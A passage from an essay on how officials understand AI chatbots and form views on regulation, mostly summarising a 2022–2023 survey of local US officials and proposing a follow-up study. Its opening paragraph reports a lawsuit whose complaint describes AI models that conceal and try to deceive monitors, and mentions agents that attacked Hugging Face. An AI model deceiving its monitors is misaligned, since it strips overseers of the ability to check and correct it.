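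*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors". Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models without enough protection. He could win on both claims even if the models had no goals, so a court wouldn't have to decide what they intended.

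Evidence of this quality is usually available only after something has gone wrong. A legislator who wants to prevent a kind of harm that has not yet happened has to rely on forecasts and expert judgment, as Sanders's bill largely does.

### How informed local officials felt

These cases involve a few prominent officials, and most officials have never published a conversation with a chatbot. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later, after it. Both surveys are now dated, since they predate reasoning panels and the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

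Only 30% felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their position, while 52% did not. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. Their opinions changed quickly all the same:

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
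| AI's overall impact to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of officials' increased worry, but Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out others. Even if ChatGPT was responsible, officials could have become more worried by using it, reading about it or hearing from voters, and only using it involves the interface directly. Most officials expected risks such as more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), but these expectations, like the public's worries about jobs, don't depend on a theory of how a language model works. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects but disagreed more about policy, so party loyalties probably explain part of what officials want to do about AI.

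Feeling uninformed is also different from being wrong. An official who admits to knowing little may ask for expert advice, while one who feels well informed may confidently hold the lookup theory. Given the illusion of explanatory depth, the 30% figure may overestimate how many officials were well informed.

Neither this survey nor the individual cases link an official's theory of chatbots to that official's judgment of a risk. To test for a link, a study could first ask legislators and their staff how a chatbot arrives at an answer, then show them an interview like Sanders's and ask how strongly the interview supports its conclusion. Half of them would also see the same chatbot give the opposite answer to a different questioner. If officials who believe the lookup theory gave the interview more weight than others did, and seeing the opposite answer removed that difference, the theory probably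 affected their judgment, though not necessarily for the worse.
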